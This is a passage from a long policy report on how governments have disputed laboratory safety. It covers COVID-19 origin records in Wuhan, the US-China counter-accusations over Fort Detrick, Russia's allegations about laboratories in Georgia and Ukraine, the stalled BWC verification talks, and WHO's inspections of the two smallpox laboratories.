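- Sample inventories and unpublished sequences from 2019, including copies of the offline database. A virus more than 99 per cent identical to the COVID-19 virus would come close to proving a laboratory connection. A complete inventory without one would count strongly against it, though staff said in 2021 that they had not yet examined every stored sample.
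- Laboratory notebooks and the raw files from sequencing machines, which would show what viruses the scientists had grown or built. A US congressional committee reported that EcoHealth Alliance tried and failed to get copies of the institute's notebooks in 2021.
- Blood taken from Shi's group in April 2019 and March 2020. The institute said that both sets had tested negative. A foreign laboratory could repeat the tests if the samples still exist and someone could confirm whose they are.
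- Sick-leave and medical records for autumn 2019, which could confirm or dispose of the American claim about ill researchers.
- Entry logs, incident reports, maintenance records and the yearly external audits. These could reveal a breach, but a breach without a matching virus would prove little.
- Records of field trips, since a researcher could have caught the virus in a bat cave. WHO would need the equivalent records from the city's disease control centre, including those of its move in December 2019.

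Evidence from the laboratories could settle the question if it showed an accident, but finding no such evidence would only make an accident less likely, because the most important event might have gone unnoticed or unrecorded. Evidence from elsewhere might therefore settle it sooner. WHO has requested 508 virus sequences from a Chinese database, taken from patients in January and February 2020, but has not received them. If a stored sample from a farmed animal in 2019 turned out to contain a close ancestor of the virus, few people would still look to the institute's sick-leave records for an answer.

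If the institute handed over its records now, outsiders would also struggle to tell an honest clean log from one that someone had edited. Before the outbreak, a safety officer who logged a torn glove or a failed filter had no reason to think the entry would matter outside the building. Since January 2020, everyone who handles the files has known which entries would be damaging.

An early record is much more convincing if an outsider received a copy before anyone had a motive to change it. The institute's 2019 notebooks have been in Chinese hands throughout, so a suspicious reader could say that someone has altered them. By contrast, the institute published part of the sequence of the virus RaTG13 in 2016 under another name, and the full genome in January 2020. Because the earlier fragment was already public, scientists abroad could match the two and establish independently that the institute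 had held the sample for years. If a foreign partner or an international body had received a sealed copy of the inventory and incident log every year, investigators could have made the same comparison for the whole laboratory.

Without such copies, China has little to gain by opening the files, even if they are clean. Critics would say that officials had edited them, and any ordinary lapse would be treated like the 2018 cable's sentence about technicians. A government with something to hide would also refuse, so other countries can learn very little from China's refusal.

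## How the COVID-19 dispute spread and lasted

Chinese and US officials began blaming each other's countries for COVID-19 in March 2020, before any foreign investigator had examined a laboratory. Both governments were still doing so in the summer of 2026. By then the dispute had affected research budgets, trade, the courts and WHO.

### The accusations of 2020 and 2021

On 12 March 2020 Zhao Lijian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, wrote on Twitter that the US Army might have brought the epidemic to Wuhan. American soldiers had competed in a military sports event there in October 2019, but he gave no evidence that any of them had been infected. Within days President Trump was calling the disease "the Chinese virus". *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, says that later that month Secretary of State Pompeo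 pressed the other G7 foreign ministers to say "Wuhan virus". They refused, and the meeting ended without a joint statement.

Laboratory safety entered the dispute only in April and May, when the 2018 cable leaked and Trump and Pompeo claimed to have seen evidence that the virus came from a Wuhan laboratory. On 24 April the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended EcoHealth Alliance's grant for studying bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In July the NIH offered to restore the money on several conditions. One was that EcoHealth arrange for outsiders to inspect the institute, which a New York charity had no power to do.

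Australia became involved in April 2020, when its prime minister, Scott Morrison, called for an independent inquiry and suggested giving international health investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. China's ambassador warned in a newspaper interview that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. In May China put duties of 80.5 per cent on Australian barley, and later added duties of up to about 200 per cent on wine. Many people saw the duties as punishment. China said it was acting against unfairly cheap exports, and it had opened the barley investigation in 2018. The warning and the duties are documented, but the link between them is inferred from the timing. China lifted the barley duties in 2023 and the wine duties in 2024.

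During 2021 the two governments answered each other's accusations more directly. On 15 January the State Department published its fact sheet about ill researchers in Wuhan. Three days later the Chinese Foreign Ministry told the US to open Fort Detrick, an army base in Maryland, and invite WHO experts in. In May President Joe Biden gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to review the origin of the virus, and in July China refused WHO's proposed laboratory audits. On 24 August, as the American review was ending, China's ambassador in Geneva wrote to WHO's director-general, arguing that if WHO still thought a laboratory accident was possible, it should investigate Fort Detrick and a coronavirus laboratory at the University of North Carolina.

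### The 2019 shutdown at Fort Detrick

Fort Detrick was the centre of the American biological weapons programme until President Richard Nixon ended it in 1969. The base now houses the US Army's main institute for defensive research on infectious diseases, which has BSL-4 laboratories.

The institute did shut down much of its work in 2019. A flood in May 2018 had damaged the steam plant that sterilised its waste water, and the chemical system that replaced the plant had leaks. Inspectors from the US CDC also found staff breaking containment procedures. In July 2019 the CDC ordered the institute to stop its research on the most dangerous pathogens. The New York Times reported the closure that August, months before COVID-19 was identified. The institute resumed limited work in November and full operations in spring 2020. The Army said nothing dangerous had got out, and there is no public evidence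 that the institute held the COVID-19 virus before the pandemic.

The Chinese government has used these facts to cast suspicion on the institute. In the white paper, it mentioned the shutdown alongside a pneumonia outbreak that July in two communities in northern Virginia, in which 54 people had symptoms and two died. It described the affected area as an hour's drive from the base and asked for the "real reasons" for the closure, but gave no evidence connecting the outbreak to the institute.

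The US made it somewhat easier for the suspicion to grow. In 2019 the CDC cited national security as its reason for not releasing more information about its decision to stop research at the laboratory. A foreign official could reasonably see the closure as a sign that American oversight worked, because a regulator had found faults and acted on them, or as a sign that a defence laboratory had serious safety problems and the government was withholding some of the details. No outside body had the right to read the inspection file and judge which view was nearer the truth.

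### Lawsuits and the publications of 2025

The state of Missouri sued China in April 2020, alleging that a laboratory had released the virus and that China had concealed information and hoarded medical supplies. Foreign states are largely immune from suits in American courts, and in 2024 an appeals court let only the hoarding claim go forward. China did not appear, and on 7 March 2025 a federal judge awarded Missouri $24.49 billion plus interest on that claim, which did not require deciding whether there had been a laboratory accident. The Chinese government called the case a farce, said it would never accept a judgment made in its absence, and promised countermeasures. In December 2025 Missouri's attorney general disclosed that the city of Wuhan, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sued the state in a Wuhan court for about $50 billion.

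On 18 April 2025 the White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) replaced government pages about COVID-19 vaccines and tests. It opened by attacking a 2020 scientific paper that argued for a natural origin. In August 2026 the page was still online, and the website's menu featured it beside pages on the January 6 riot and the Kennedy assassination files.

China published its white paper 12 days later and used it to complain about the White House page. Reuters' *China releases white paper on COVID-19 origins tracing, Xinhua reports* (2025) says that China also used the paper to tell the US to stop pretending "to be deaf and dumb", and that China's National Health Commission said the next stage of the search for the virus's origins should focus on the US.

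The white paper's strongest-looking evidence for an American origin, a CDC study of stored blood, is weak. The study found antibodies in 106 of 7,389 samples given by people in nine states between 13 December 2019 and 17 January 2020. A test with a 1% false positive rate would produce about 74 positives from that many samples even if nobody had been infected. Even the earliest samples were taken after the first known patients in Wuhan fell ill. An NIH project found nine positives among 24,079 samples, the first from 7 January 2020. That would fit a few undetected infections in travellers and is not evidence of a laboratory origin.

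Elsewhere the white paper misdescribes American findings. It says the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, concluded that the Wuhan institute had kept strict safety protocols. But in ODNI's 2023 report, the agencies judged that some of the institute's researchers had probably not taken adequate precautions.

The Chinese government eventually asked the US to give WHO its data on early suspected cases and to disclose what it does at Fort Detrick and at laboratories it supports abroad. The National Health Commission's *China releases white paper on Covid-19 prevention, control and origins tracing* (2025) repeated the call for a thorough investigation in the US. These requests are reasonable to make of any country with such laboratories, and they closely resemble what WHO had been asking of China, without success, since 2021.

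### The American releases of June 2026

Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing director of national intelligence, made two announcements in her last weeks in office. On 12 June, ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026) announced new evidence that the US had long funded more than 120 "biolabs" in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. *DNI Gabbard Declassifies Evidence Showing US Has Continued to Fund Dangerous Biolabs* (Heine, 2026) reported her as saying that some of them did dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, and that powerful people had covered up the laboratories' existence. But the Pentagon had publicly described its support for Ukrainian laboratories in 2022. The number of laboratories that received American money also does not show what they study or how well they contain it.

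On 18 June Gabbard released nearly 400 pages on the origin of COVID-19. Congress had ordered such a release in December 2025. ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) lists 67 items, including the two 2018 embassy cables about the Wuhan BSL-4 laboratory. More than eight years later, the official American case still included a description of the laboratory's first week in operation.

The most important new document was an assessment dated 27 May 2020 by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that also does intelligence work. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* quotes its main findings. The analysts listed four things that an accident with a modified coronavirus would have required:

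- access to a closely related virus;
- a method for altering coronaviruses;
- experiments involving the human ACE2 receptor;
- safety failures or accidents in coronavirus research.

They judged that all the necessary conditions were present at the Wuhan institute in mid-to-late 2019, but did not conclude that an accident had happened. They gave "equal weight" to a leak of a modified virus, a leak of a natural virus and natural emergence outside any laboratory.

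If the analysts meant that the three explanations were equally probable, they thought a laboratory accident of some kind was twice as likely as a natural origin. But they may have meant only that they could not rank the three. Either way, the conditions are weak evidence, because a laboratory can meet all of them for years without causing an outbreak. Large parts of the assessment remain blacked out, so outsiders can't fully judge the basis for the fourth condition, which concerns competence.

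Gabbard's office, ODNI, claimed much more than the documents show. Its statement, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, treats a laboratory origin as established and accuses Anthony Fauci of manipulating the intelligence assessments and lying to Congress. The e-mails show officials receiving briefings from Fauci and discussing scientists he had recommended. One e-mail described him as an expert who "probably knows better than most" whom to consult, according to Fox News. But officials decided against asking him to review their 2021 assessment, because people would see a conflict of interest. A CIA officer, James Erdman, had testified in May that managers had altered or buried analysts' findings that favoured a laboratory leak, although he acknowledged finding no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. The CIA dismissed his testimony as political theatre.

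On 29 July Fauci appeared before a Senate committee under subpoena and refused to answer questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. He said the chairman, Rand Paul, had called him only to obtain something that could put him in prison. Biden had pardoned Fauci in January 2025, but the pardon would not have covered false statements made at the hearing. Before the hearing, Paul released about 1,100 pages of Fauci's pandemic diary and said they contradicted Fauci's public testimony. Democrats called the hearing a partisan exercise (Popli, 2026, *Fauci Pleads the Fifth at Senate Hearing on COVID*).

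Chinese commentators had meanwhile taken up the figure of 120 laboratories. On 30 June the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked whether the laboratories had collected samples from other countries, whether they broke the BWC, and whether the US was secretly continuing to develop offensive weapons. The same day, Zhitongcaijing (2026), a Chinese financial news service, carried a commentary calling on the US to clarify its overseas laboratory work "comprehensively and thoroughly". In August Shen Yi, a columnist for the Chinese news site Guancha, repeated the newspaper's questions to introduce a long history of American biological warfare research.

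Gabbard, the US intelligence director, had aimed her announcement at American officials who, she said, had misled the public. Chinese writers could now cite her as their source, and they used her claim to question American intent. No safety audit of the 120 laboratories could settle questions about intent.

### What the dispute cost

The cuts to research funding are the easiest harm to trace. The Wuhan institute had received only about $600,000 from NIH through EcoHealth Alliance. In 2023 the US health department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, partly because it had not handed over records NIH had requested. The department barred EcoHealth for five years in January 2025, and the organisation has since closed. In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order to end federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate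 oversight. These measures may have stopped some unsafe experiments, but they also ended one of the few arrangements under which Americans could ask the Wuhan institute for its records, although the institute had already stopped complying.

The dispute's damage to scientific cooperation in general is much harder to estimate. The 1979 science and technology agreement between the United States and China lapsed in August 2024, and the version they signed that December is narrower. But American worries about espionage and advanced technology would probably have led to much the same result without a pandemic. Travel restrictions also kept scientists apart for three years. Blaming the whole decline on the dispute would therefore greatly overstate its effect.

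WHO lost its largest donor, the United States. Trump suspended American payments in April 2020 and announced a withdrawal that May. Biden reversed the decision, but Trump ordered the withdrawal again on 20 January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The US had provided about $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023. WHO's members approved a budget for 2026 and 2027 that was about a fifth smaller than planned. Trump's stated complaints were that WHO had mishandled the pandemic, had failed to reform and was not independent enough of its members, especially China. The laboratory question was only part of that quarrel. In January 2025 the US also told CDC staff to stop working with WHO. China then accused the US of hiding its human cases of bird flu, much as the US had accused China of hiding early cases of COVID-19.

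The US also left the negotiations on the Pandemic Agreement in January 2025. Other countries still adopted the agreement that May, by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions. The longest delays have come from a separate disagreement over what poorer countries should receive in return for sharing pathogens. It is plausible that governments kept laboratory safety out of the text partly to avoid another dispute about Wuhan, but no public negotiating record establishes this.

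### How doubt turned into counter-accusation

The exchanges since 2020 follow a pattern that can be set out in steps:

1. Foreign governments doubted the Wuhan laboratories' safety, and had no inventories or inspection reports from before the outbreak with which to settle the doubt.
2. They asked for access. Morrison wanted inspectors in April 2020, NIH set its conditions that July, and WHO proposed audits a year later.
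3. Chinese officials took the requests as accusations. American leaders had already blamed a Wuhan laboratory, and nobody was asking to audit laboratories in other countries.
4. China refused. Agreeing would have looked like admitting that the suspicion was reasonable, and the records might have contained something embarrassing even if no accident had occurred.
5. Critics treated the refusal as a sign of guilt and a reason for more pressure. In August 2026 the writer Jianli Yang argued that the US should stop letting China "plead the Fifth" and should lead a campaign to compel its cooperation, according to IANS's *Covid victims deserve truth and US can compel China* (2026).
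6. China made a counter-accusation, with its own demand for access to Fort Detrick.

The sixth step repeats the sequence with the countries' roles reversed. The US did not invite WHO to inspect Fort Detrick, and Chinese officials cited its silence as a reason for suspicion. The dates, demands and refusals are on record. The motives in the third and fourth steps are partly supposition, because Chinese officials have explained their objections in public but nobody outside the government knows what they discussed in private.

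The pattern describes how the dispute continued better than how it began. When Zhao accused the US Army in March 2020, no foreign government had formally asked to see a laboratory, so there was no refusal for anyone to interpret.

### Whether safety was only the occasion

One rival explanation is that the two governments were already adversaries and had failures at home to explain, so they would have quarrelled regardless of conditions in Wuhan's laboratories. The chronology gives this considerable support. The countries had been in a trade war since 2018, and the CDC had cut its staff in Beijing from about 47 to 14 before the pandemic. In early 2020, many Chinese people were angry that police had reprimanded a Wuhan doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the disease that later killed him. In the US, a president seeking re-election faced criticism of his slow response. The Chinese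 white paper makes this argument about the US at length but does not apply it to China.

The events of 2026 fit the explanation even better. Gabbard released her documents just before her departure, during a fight over her succession, and directed her statement mainly at an American. The Senate hearing was about whether Fauci had lied. Neither the release nor the hearing could reveal much about the safety of a laboratory in Wuhan or anywhere else.

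Still, people with little to gain from American elections had the same doubts. WHO's director-general and most of its expert panel wanted the Wuhan records, and 13 other governments joined the US in criticising the 2021 study. After the presidency changed parties, the Biden administration carried out its own review and imposed the 2023 funding ban. The e-mails Gabbard released are some of the most useful evidence because they were not written for the public. In March 2020 an American analyst told colleagues that natural explanations remained plausible and that they should "pin it down hard" before blaming the institute. The analyst was trying to answer a factual question without enough information. Taiwan's laboratory infection in 2003, which ended quietly, suggests that rivalry alone doesn't reliably produce a dispute, though nobody died in that case.

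Politics probably started the dispute and largely determined its timing and tone, while the lack of trusted records probably kept it going. A politician in either country could make a claim about a foreign laboratory, and no one could refute it with a document that both sides would accept.

Better records would have helped only up to a point. For years Americans have had the grant files that show what NIH paid for in Wuhan, and they still disagree about whether the agency funded gain-of-function research, largely because Fauci relies on the government's narrow definition of the term and his critics use a broader one. Governments that want to judge a foreign laboratory by its records would therefore need to agree beforehand on what counts as dangerous work and what counts as a failure.

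## Russia's accusations against laboratories in Georgia and Ukraine

For more than a decade, Russia has accused the United States of using laboratories in Georgia and Ukraine for biological weapons work. Both host countries and the US deny it, and no good public evidence supports the accusation. But other governments have reason not to rely on denials alone, because a persuasive Soviet denial once turned out to be false.

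### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and people living or working downwind began to fall ill. In March 1980 the US asked about the outbreak, and the Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals. Anthrax did occur in livestock in the region, and the KGB had taken away the hospital records. In 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to the US to present the meat explanation in more detail. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had invited them, found it plausible.

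President Boris Yeltsin admitted in May 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city the next month, and the team worked out where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. In 1994 it reported in the journal *Science* that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the dead had inhaled the spores.

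The decisive evidence therefore came from weather records, victims' movements and preserved tissue, none of it held by the military. The BWC had been in force since 1975, but it gave the US no right to visit the compound. Foreign experts had only the denial and the doctors' account, which were much the same as what an innocent government would have said, and some very able people judged them wrongly.

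### What the US paid for and what Russia alleged

After the Soviet Union broke up, the US Defense Department began paying to secure the weapons and dangerous materials left in the successor states, through its Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. The biological part of the programme rebuilt laboratories, moved scattered pathogen collections into safer storage and trained staff to detect outbreaks. The department did this work in Ukraine under a 2005 agreement with the country's health ministry. Russia's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) cites that agreement as the legal basis for the American projects. The department said in 2022 that it had supported 46 Ukrainian laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites over two decades.

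Georgia's main laboratory under the programme is the Richard Lugar Center for Public Health Research in Tbilisi, which opened in 2013 and is named after the US senator who promoted the work. It had the first BSL-3 laboratory in the region. Georgia now owns and runs the centre, but the US Army's Walter Reed research institute rents part of it, and nine American military staff worked there in 2018.

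Russia had some grounds for asking questions, because the US defence department was paying for pathogen laboratories near Russia's borders and had soldiers working in one of them. If the Russian army had a laboratory in Mexico, the US government would surely want to know about it.

In October 2018 Igor Kirillov, the commander of Russia's chemical and biological defence troops, said that illegal experiments at Georgia's Lugar Center had killed more than 73 people, according to Agenda.ge's *International experts explore the activities of Lugar Center* (2018). *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes how Russia ran a low-level campaign of accusations about Ukraine for years, then escalated it after invading in February 2022. Russian officials produced documents that they said came from captured laboratories. They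 alleged, among other things, that scientists were studying migratory birds as a way to carry disease into Russia.

In the first weeks of the war, Russian officials cited orders to destroy pathogen samples as proof that Ukraine was hiding a weapons programme. WHO then told Reuters that it had advised Ukraine to destroy high-threat pathogens so that shelling or a power failure would not release them. A laboratory might have destroyed its samples either for safety or to hide weapons work, so the orders alone could not prove Russia's claim.

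### The visit to the Lugar Center

In July 2018 Georgia invited every BWC member, including Russia, to send experts to the Lugar Center. Germany offered to pay the travel costs so that poorer countries could take part. The visit took place on 14 and 15 November without any Russian participants. Nineteen experts and diplomats came from 17 countries, including the US, the UK, Germany, Iraq, Mali, Malaysia and Kazakhstan, according to Georgia and Germany's *Building Confidence through Transparency* (2018). Observers from the EU's diplomatic service, the BWC's secretariat and King's College London, three in all, joined them.

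The visitors saw a great deal in two days. All of them toured the BSL-2 laboratories, and the next day four specialists spent three hours in the BSL-3 laboratory while the others went through the warehouses, the incinerator and the administrative building. They had access to the American unit's laboratory and offices, where staff told them that none of the research was classified. They interviewed scientists, engineers and guards, and watched a demonstration of the electronic system that tracks every pathogen sample. They also read maintenance and training records and minutes of the biosafety committee.

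The Georgian scientists volunteered that part of the building had failed its certification as BSL-3 space and that staff were using it for lower-risk work. They also said that of more than 3,400 samples taken the previous year from soil, ticks, rodents, food and patients, 18 had yielded a confirmed culture of an especially dangerous pathogen.

Led by a Malaysian defence ministry expert, the visitors wrote their report in private. They found that the staff numbers, floor space and pathogens matched Georgia's yearly BWC declaration and that safety measures met international standards. They reported that they had "observed nothing that was inconsistent with prophylactic, protective and other peaceful purposes". The King's College observer, Filippa Lentzos, submitted a separate account. In *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia*, Lentzos (2018) recalls that the team had no real disagreements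 but spent nearly three hours on a text of 11 short paragraphs because everyone knew how governments would use it.

The visit had limits. Georgia gave itself nearly four months to prepare. Escorts accompanied the visitors everywhere, and the hosts could restrict access on grounds such as national security. Visitors could not bring cameras but could ask the escorts to take photographs. The US, whose conduct was in question, supplied one of the visiting experts. Nobody took samples. The report doesn't mention the alleged deaths. Investigating them would have required patients' medical records more than a tour of the building.

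Georgia also turned the first morning into a press event. More than a dozen journalists filmed the visitors getting off their bus, and at least one Russian television channel was there. A deputy foreign minister called the visit a "tool to counter false media propaganda". Several of the government experts could not speak freely in front of the cameras, so they asked nothing in that session.

Russia, China, the US, the UK and Sweden commented when Georgia presented the results in Geneva that December. Lentzos lists their points without saying who made which. One was that such visits lack a robust method and can therefore lead to politically motivated conclusions. Another was whether visitors should take samples. Lentzos herself thought that the formal interviews, written questions and map coordinates had made the visit look too much like an investigation, and that future hosts should drop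 them. Dropping them may be right for a visit between friendly governments that want to compare practices, but they were among this visit's main strengths as a way to answer an accusation.

Sampling would have been of limited use. The centre openly keeps dangerous pathogens for diagnosis and research, so finding traces of one would not have proved wrongdoing. Samples might have revealed a pathogen missing from the inventory, but a host trying to hide one would have had months to remove the traces.

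Russia kept making its accusations. It also proposed that the yearly BWC declarations cover military laboratories a country operates abroad, and it was still pressing for this in Geneva in August 2026. The proposal is plainly aimed at the US, but it is fairly sensible, because the Americans had already described their work in Tbilisi to 17 countries and would reveal little by declaring it every year.

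### The consultation and the Security Council vote of 2022

The BWC has two procedures for a government that suspects another of breaking the treaty. Under Article V, members promise to consult one another to solve any problem, and any member can request a formal meeting of all members. Article VI allows a member to complain to the UN Security Council and obliges the others to cooperate if the Council decides to investigate. Russia used both procedures within five months. It had already brought its claims to the Council three times in spring 2022 (Quinn, 2022, *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention*).

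Only Cuba had requested an Article V meeting before. In 1997 it accused the US of spreading crop pests from the air, but the members could not agree on what had happened. They published almost nothing about the discussion, according to Think Global Health.

On 29 June 2022, Russia requested a formal consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Members met briefly on 26 August and then from 5 to 9 September. The sessions were private and had no summary records, though governments could publish their own papers. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) lists 89 participating members. Russia presented its questions on the first full day, Ukraine and the US answered over two days, and 42 countries then made statements. The report says that members welcomed all three countries' efforts to clarify their positions, and that "no consensus was reached regarding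 the outcome".

The meeting was almost certain to end without a finding because BWC members decide by consensus. The US could block a finding against itself, and Russia could block a finding that its charges were baseless. Individual countries' positions are more informative. No other country formally accused the US or Ukraine of a breach. *Russia’s alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counts eight countries that gave Russia limited support and more than five times as many that backed the US and Ukraine.

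Some of Russia's arguments deserved an answer on their merits. Russia's *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022) argues that outsiders need to know which diseases trouble Ukraine before they can judge what its laboratories are for. A laboratory that ignored local diseases and grew large amounts of an exotic pathogen would indeed be suspicious. But a mismatch with the most common local diseases is weak evidence of a weapons programme. Public health laboratories also watch for rare diseases, because a few cases can become an emergency, and the American programme existed partly to secure dangerous strains left over from Soviet times.

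On 24 October Russia complained to the Council that the US and Ukraine had not given the "necessary explanations". It attached a draft resolution to set up a commission of inquiry, which would report by 30 November, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, calls the request unprecedented. The commission would have consisted of all 15 Council members, including both Russia and the US. It would have had about a month to examine laboratories in Ukraine during the war.

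On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the resolution; the US, the UK and France voted against it; and the Council's ten elected members abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance*. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without the veto.

One abstaining country said that Russia's allegations lacked evidence, but others may have abstained only to keep out of a quarrel between great powers, so the abstentions don't show that the Council judged the allegations false. UN disarmament officials had told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that the UN had neither the mandate nor the means to investigate. Even when the case for an inquiry is stronger, a permanent member can veto it, as the Soviet Union could have done in 1980 with any Council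 inquiry into Sverdlovsk.

### Whom the openness persuaded

The visit to Tbilisi persuaded the people who went. Their governments ranged from the US to Kazakhstan, a military ally of Russia that also had an American-funded laboratory, and the experts agreed on every paragraph of their report. It is harder to show that the visit persuaded anyone else. Few countries supported Russia in 2022, but by then the dispute was mainly about Ukraine, which had not hosted a comparable visit, and the invasion had already turned many governments against Russia.

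The visit did not change Russia's public position. If the Russian government knew its charges were false, as most Western governments believe, no visit could have changed that position, because the charges helped justify a war. If some Russian officials sincerely believed the charges, a two-day escorted visit with no Russian present was unlikely to persuade them. An offer of repeat visits at short notice, with Russian experts on the team, would have helped distinguish these possibilities, because a government that refused would have found it harder to complain about how the visit was conducted.

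It also mattered whether the doubt was about competence or intent. The list of things to check for competence is fairly short, and the Tbilisi team got through much of it in two days, although neither account mentions a log of accidents or near misses. If a filter is faulty, the owner can replace it and invite the inspectors back. Suspicion about intent has no such natural end, because the same strains and equipment can serve a vaccine project or a weapons project, and an accuser who has seen one innocent building can always point to another. UN inspectors in Iraq had far stronger powers than the visitors to Tbilisi, including the right to arrive unannounced. They began work in 1991, but Iraq did not admit to an offensive biological programme until 1995.

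A denial also doesn't settle the matter for third parties. In June 2026, Tulsi Gabbard revived the subject with an announcement about American-funded laboratories abroad, including about 40 in Ukraine, and Chinese commentators took it up. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, wrote that she was echoing Russian disinformation, and Raymond (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*. One of the concerns in the announcement was legitimate. ODNI said that American agencies had earlier warned that a laboratory in Ukraine probably held dangerous pathogens and was vulnerable to Russian attack or seizure. That warning was about the laboratory's security and doesn't imply any work on weapons.

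### Why the BWC has no inspectors

The governments that negotiated the BWC left inspections out. The Soviet Union opposed them, and Western governments accepted a treaty without them partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value. After Yeltsin's admission about Sverdlovsk, the US, the UK and Russia agreed to visit one another's sites. They made a few visits in 1993 and 1994, but Russia would not open its military laboratories and the arrangement lapsed.

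BWC members began negotiating a binding protocol in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had a full draft. It would have created an inspectorate that relied mainly on compulsory declarations, routine visits to randomly chosen sites, and investigations on request. The US rejected the draft that July. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat, and that inspectors would learn the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies.

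The first objection was probably right. A state that hid a weapons programme would have left it out of its declarations, and few inspectors would have found it by chance. But the protocol would have been more useful for laboratories with nothing to hide. A team that the host did not choose could have visited a centre like the one in Tbilisi without being prompted by an accusation, and Georgia could have cited the results when Kirillov made his claims.

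Verification returned to the agenda only in December 2022, three months after the consultation on Ukraine, when the members' review conference set up a working group to develop measures to strengthen the treaty, "including possible legally-binding measures" (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). By February 2026 the group had broadly agreed that the next review conference, in 2027, should create a further working group on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' daily reports on the talks (2026).

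In August the secretariat calculated that members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the group's final report. All of it remains provisional until they adopt the whole text by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected in recent sessions, but the US also questioned the words "legally-binding". Some of the hardest arguments were about matters other than laboratories, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out the long dispute over export controls on biological materials and technology. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process could implode if members failed to agree.

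The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the group was still discussing a path towards stronger compliance and verification that day. Even if the members adopt the whole draft, it provides for more talks about verification but no inspectors. The next review conference after 2027 is due in 2032, so a government accused before then will probably have to choose its own visitors, as Georgia did.

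## The two smallpox laboratories that are inspected from outside

Since 1999, WHO has sent teams of international experts to inspect two BSL-4 laboratories, one belonging to the US CDC in Atlanta and the other to Vector, a Russian state research centre in Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk. They are the only laboratories that WHO's members allow to keep variola virus, which causes smallpox. The inspectors read records, grade the faults they find and return to check whether staff have corrected them. The inspections have continued through the war in Ukraine and the American withdrawal from WHO, but Koltsovo once went more than four and a half years without one.

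### How the inspections began

WHO confirmed the eradication of smallpox in 1980, and by the mid-1980s governments had moved all known stocks of the virus to two centres, one in the Soviet Union and one in the US. A WHO expert committee then recommended destroying those stocks. Experts or the World Health Assembly proposed destroying them in 1993, then 1995, then 1999, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999). When WHO surveyed its 191 members in 1998, only 79 replied, of which 74 wanted the virus destroyed and one was against.

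The inspections began as a condition of keeping the virus. In January 1999, five members of the expert committee favoured destroying it that June, two favoured destroying it eventually and two wanted to keep it. The committee advised that WHO should visit both laboratories at least every five years if governments delayed destruction again. The Assembly did delay it, and WHO teams inspected the two sites in October 1999 and February 2000. They judged the storage conditions "fully satisfactory", according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000). In 2002 the Assembly asked WHO to continue regular inspections to confirm strict containment, in a text that the WHO Regional Office for Africa later reprinted.

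The Assembly set the current mandate in resolution WHA60.1, adopted in May 2007. It asked WHO's director-general to maintain inspections of both laboratories every two years, to ensure that storage and research meet "the highest requirements for biosafety and biosecurity". WHO must also publish the inspection reports, after removing sensitive scientific and security details.

Lim (2007), in *WHA Agrees on “Major Review” of Smallpox Virus Research*, recounts that Thailand wanted the reports published in full, while the US did not want them to "fall into the wrong hands". WHO staff sided with the US, arguing that terrorists might use the details. Lim's article is sympathetic to groups that campaigned for destroying the virus, but the final text does contain the redaction clause she describes. Vector's delegation to the Assembly accepted the wording, according to the WHO Regional Office for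 Europe's *Matters arising out of resolutions and decisions of the World Health Assembly* (2007).

WHA60.1, like the Assembly's other resolutions on laboratory safety, is a recommendation. It directs WHO to inspect the laboratories but does not legally oblige the US or Russia to admit the inspectors, so every visit depends on the host country's consent.

Governments have never settled their argument about destroying the virus. In 2011 the US and Russia proposed waiting five years before discussing a date, while many other countries wanted the virus destroyed as soon as possible. After two days they agreed to return to the subject in three years (Medical Xpress, 2011). The 2024 Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for research, with a review planned for 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

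### The 2017 inspection in Atlanta

The report that WHO (2018) published on its visit to Atlanta from 8 to 12 May 2017 shows how an inspection works.

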